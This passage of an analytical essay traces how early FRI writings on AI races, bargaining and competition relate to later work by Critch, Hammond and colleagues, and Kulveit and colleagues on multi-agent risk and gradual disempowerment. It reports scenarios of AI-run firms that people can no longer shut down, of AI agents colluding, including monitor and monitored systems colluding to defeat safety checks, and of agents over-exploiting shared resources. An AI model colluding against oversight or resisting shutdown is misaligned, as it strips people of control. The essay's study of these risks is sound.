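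Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved better. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can show when this is true. In the earlier case of two teams with an enmity of 1, where team A is 0.2 ahead of team B, A chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If A chose complete safety instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 20 per cent.

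A's caution greatly reduces the risk in a race against B alone, but it makes no difference once a third team, C, is 0.2 behind B. If A insists on complete safety, B takes the lead and has to worry about C, so B chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is still 80 per cent. To lower the risk, someone would have to change the incentives of all the teams, for example through a treaty or a merger.

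The Uber crash was also an accident, so structural risk is not a neat third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, accepts that the term could refer to risks with especially important structural causes, but warns that the category would have vague boundaries. The term is most useful for asking why something went wrong.

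### Critch on disasters without a culprit

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked what would happen once one person could reliably get one powerful AI system to do as they wished. They expected this arrangement to end soon, because the system's makers would have reasons to sell copies, other laboratories would try to reproduce it, and outsiders would want a share of control. Many people would then rely on many systems, and methods designed for one person and one system might not keep them all safe.

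*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrated this with a story about companies that let software manage them. Companies that refuse to do so fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and for a while people enjoy cheap goods and generous retirement payments. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, it is too late to shut the companies down, because the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

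In one version of the story managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do, but both end the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Correcting one company or one AI system would therefore not prevent the disaster.

It is unclear how much the individual systems are to blame. In the story, training for productivity has given each company's software opaque objectives, so it may already be serving its owners badly. Software that served them well would presumably warn them that the oxygen was running out, but the warning would achieve little if one company's owners expected every other company to carry on.

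### Three kinds of failure among AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They choose actions that don't fit together | Two cars follow different rules for letting an ambulance pass |
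| Conflict | Partly different | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Fishing fleets empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Often different | They cooperate when people need them to compete | Pricing programs keep prices high |

Better AI will probably reduce miscoordination, because more capable agents can communicate with and predict each other. But it could make conflict and collusion worse, since those arise from what the agents are trying to achieve. Making each agent faithful to its owner is not enough to prevent conflict, because agents can still fight on behalf of owners whose interests diverge.

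Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources, including a lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. The test dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures. Some, such as private information and commitments that others can't trust, were already familiar from Fearon's work on war. Others concern the behaviour of large groups. For example, in May 2010 the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could follow. Later studies concluded that the programs did not cause the crash, but most experts agree that they contributed to it.

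### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger that requires neither a war nor a plot by AI systems. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all the work, firms and governments will lose this reason to serve people.

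Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60. AI then takes over most jobs and raises production to 1,000, and people receive 100 of those units from investments and welfare payments. They are richer than before, but their share has fallen to 10 per cent, and most production now serves somebody or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the prices of land, energy and other necessities fivefold, 100 units will buy only what 20 used to, and people will be poorer than when they worked. In the extreme case, people struggle to meet even basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

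The government could tax AI companies to support everyone else, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on natural resource revenues and are less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Protecting people through culture or regulation raises similar problems, because increasingly wealthy companies can pay for lobbying and advertising. Limits on AI would also cost money, so countries that adopted them might fall behind those that didn't.

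Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

The argument is most convincing about incentives. It is weaker as a forecast, because people who still have votes, property and armies could use them to protect their position before they lost it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A war or an economic collapse could break that pattern. Tomasik paid more attention to such shocks in his essay on how disasters might lead to a race for AGI.

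### Where the early writings and the later accounts agree

Both Tomasik and Armstrong's team had warned by 2013 that competitors would skimp on precautions to win. Uber's engineers skimped on them on a small scale, when the survival of their unit was at stake. Tomasik assumed that the first AI could take over the world, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology makes competition *appear* to be winner-take-all. This change is useful because rivals who only believe that the winner will take everything might change their minds, whereas rivals in Tomasik's race have good reason to be afraid.

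Tomasik also came close to the structural perspective in a passage on nanotechnology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the arms race essay includes Mike Treder's argument that countries able to make their own goods and energy would trade less, and so have less reason not to strike first. Here the technology makes war more likely by working as intended. Tomasik replied that countries would still be desperate to trade knowledge about nanotechnology, though the leader might attack before the others caught up. He wrote this passage by February 2016, almost three years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article appeared.

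Tomasik asked why rivals fight when a settlement would leave both better off, and Hammond and colleagues define conflict in almost the same terms. Critch and Krueger propose a compromise much like Tomasik's for two teams racing to build AI. A trusted third party would help the teams agree on which would probably win. They could then merge, giving the likely winner slightly more influence.

Tomasik left open how rivals would enforce such a bargain. Critch and Krueger suggest dividing control of the AI, for example by requiring passwords from several partners before it will run. Each partner could then stop the others from misusing it. But if society came to depend on the AI, anyone able to shut it down could threaten to do so.

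Hammond and colleagues share Baumann's concern with extortion, and expect that the ability to make binding commitments would help extortionists as well as peacemakers. For example, a ransomware gang earns more if its victims are sure that paying will get their files back. In their examples, threateners target data, secrets or computing power, or have weapons to use. Baumann, Sotala and Gloor also worried about threats to create suffering.

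Sotala and Gloor feared a race to the bottom in which firms with miserable digital workers might outgrow firms with contented ones. In the accounts by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, firms run by AI outgrow firms run by people. In both races, anyone who holds back loses ground to those who don't, but the victims are digital workers in the first and people in the second. If contented digital workers turned out to be the most productive, Sotala and Gloor's fear would largely disappear, but people could still lose their influence to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

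### What the early writings leave out

The early FRI essays contain little about institutions slipping out of human control while continuing to function. Tomasik comes closest in his fictional history of a world where digital assistants come to lead whole countries, but he does not ask whether the assistants' owners still have any influence.

His account of bargaining does explain why they might not. He accepted that shares in a settlement depend on power, so animals and sentient software benefit only if someone powerful cares about them. If AI made human labour worthless, most people would depend on the powerful in the same way. He didn't draw this conclusion, perhaps because the parties in his examples are movements and nations whose power comes from human supporters.

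Collusion is missing from the essays for a different reason. FRI's writers hoped that powerful AIs would reach agreements, and paid little attention to agreements that harm others. Tomasik knew that cooperation can hurt outsiders, since his examples of good races included prisoners who help the police by informing on each other. But he did not consider the case where the prisoners are AI systems. Hammond and colleagues consider nearly that case. Several proposals for keeping AI safe use one system to check another, and they may fail if the two systems learn to collude.

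The early writings also say little about how many ordinary systems might affect each other by accident. The closest passage is again near the end of the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the arms race essay, where Tomasik quotes the arms control writer Mark Gubrud. Gubrud feared a confrontation between robotic armies run by "AI systems too complex for anyone to understand". He was describing hostile armies, but systems can also interfere with each other without hostility.

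Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. They failed even though both followed their training and had the same goal of letting the ambulance through.

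The experiment shows that testing each system separately can miss such failures. It doesn't show how often they will happen on real roads, because the researchers chose incompatible rules on purpose and GPT-3.5 is an old model. Neither Tomasik's compromises nor Baumann's surrogate goals would have helped, because the two models had nothing to bargain over.

Some of FRI's concerns are equally hard to find in the later accounts. When Hammond and colleagues discuss "welfare" in the management of shared resources, they mean how well a group of agents achieves its objectives, and they explicitly exclude wellbeing. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens to people. A conflict in which digital minds suffered but every human institution survived would be a disaster by FRI's standards, but it would fall largely outside the scope of both later works.

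### Whether the later authors drew on FRI

FRI's authors may have written about these risks first without influencing the later accounts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name no one from FRI in their article or its acknowledgements. Kulveit and colleagues cite nothing published by FRI or the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Hammond and colleagues cite nothing by Tomasik, Althaus or Sotala. They do cite a 2020 paper that Baumann co-wrote on incentives for learning agents, but not his essays on surrogate goals.

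The report by Hammond and colleagues is nonetheless clearly linked to FRI, since Clifton was among its organisers and Oesterheld among its main contributors. It describes Clifton's 2020 agenda as highly relevant. The main difference is that the report concentrates on the risks themselves, while Clifton's agenda sets out research questions. The report also cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements, which grew out of Oesterheld's earlier work on surrogate goals at FRI.

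For the other accounts, common sources are a better explanation of the similarities:

- Tomasik took his analysis of war from Fearon and his bargaining rule from Nash, and Hammond and colleagues cite both.
- Critch credits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Tomasik had used in 2013.
- Critch and Kulveit's team both cite Scott Alexander's 2016 description of an economy of automated companies that no longer needs people. Sotala and Gloor had used an earlier essay by Alexander on destructive competition.
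- Kulveit and colleagues, like Sotala and Gloor, cite Hanson's 2016 book on uploads and two works by Bostrom. In one of them, from 2002, Bostrom had already warned that evolutionary development might erode humanity's core values.

Carl Shulman also links the essays to the later work, because Tomasik credited him for many of the ideas in his own essay on compromise, and Kulveit and colleagues thank him for conversations and feedback.

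A missing citation doesn't prove that someone never came across an idea, especially in a small field where people talk to each other. Dafoe says in a note to his 2018 research agenda on AI governance that it draws on "the body of thinking and insight in the community". Kulveit himself contributed to the report with Clifton and Oesterheld. Still, good evidence of FRI's influence exists only for the work on bargaining, commitment and threats. FRI wrote early about races and gradual disempowerment, but others could easily have reached the same conclusions independently.

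### Did the focus on one superintelligence lead to neglect?

Critics argue that AI safety researchers for years pictured one superintelligence with one goal and neglected what many systems might do together. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that technical research on catastrophic AI risk had mostly dealt with one person and one system. Critch had worked in that tradition himself as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hammond and colleagues still considered risks from multiple agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied" in 2025, and Kulveit and colleagues complained that discussions concentrated on misuse and sudden takeovers.

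FRI's essays are evidence against the strongest version of this charge, that nobody in the field had noticed the problem. By the end of 2014, Tomasik had written seven essays on cooperation, Armstrong and colleagues had modelled an AI race, and Bostrom had discussed races and economies of competing uploads in a widely read book. They took competition seriously because they expected superintelligence to have such large effects. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor instead criticized earlier work for mostly treating extinction as the worst possible outcome.

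But the subject was marginal. FRI had a tiny budget, and most of its work on competition consisted of informal web essays. Tomasik suspected that technical safety research was worth more than the international cooperation he was recommending, and in 2014 he gave very low priority to influencing whether the future had one AI power or several.

Assuming a single winner also limited what FRI's writers looked for. If the first AGI takes over the world, competition matters mainly because it affects how carefully people build that AGI and whose values it serves. That leaves little reason to study how thousands of AI systems might interact over decades, or what happens to voters and workers in the meantime. Tomasik dropped the assumption in his 2014 essay but still predicted a singleton. This supports the critics more than FRI's small budget does, because it shows that the idea of a single superintelligence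 shaped the work even of someone interested in competition.

This picture may not have been the main cause of the neglect. Hammond and colleagues give two simpler reasons, that groups of advanced AI agents were rare and that researchers hadn't yet learned to control even one. In 2013 nobody could have run the driving experiment, because no language model could drive a simulated car. Researchers could reasonably have decided to start with one system, because an owner who can't control an AI can't keep promises to others about what it will do.

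That decision looks worse if the problems of having many AI systems arise soon after someone solves the problem of controlling one. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view, in which people with obedient AI systems could settle their differences through ordinary politics, as governments did when they agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That treaty came in 1987, 14 years after the scientific discovery. On the pessimistic view, events could move too fast for this, as they did in the 2010 stock market crash. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know which view was right, and recommended preparing in advance.

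More people are now studying the risks from interactions between AI agents. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing groups of AI agents for collusion, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (August 2026) catalogues failures in how agents interact, along with possible controls. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues could still attribute the neglect of these risks partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems, but the Australian report opens with the observation that organisations are deploying AI agents rapidly.
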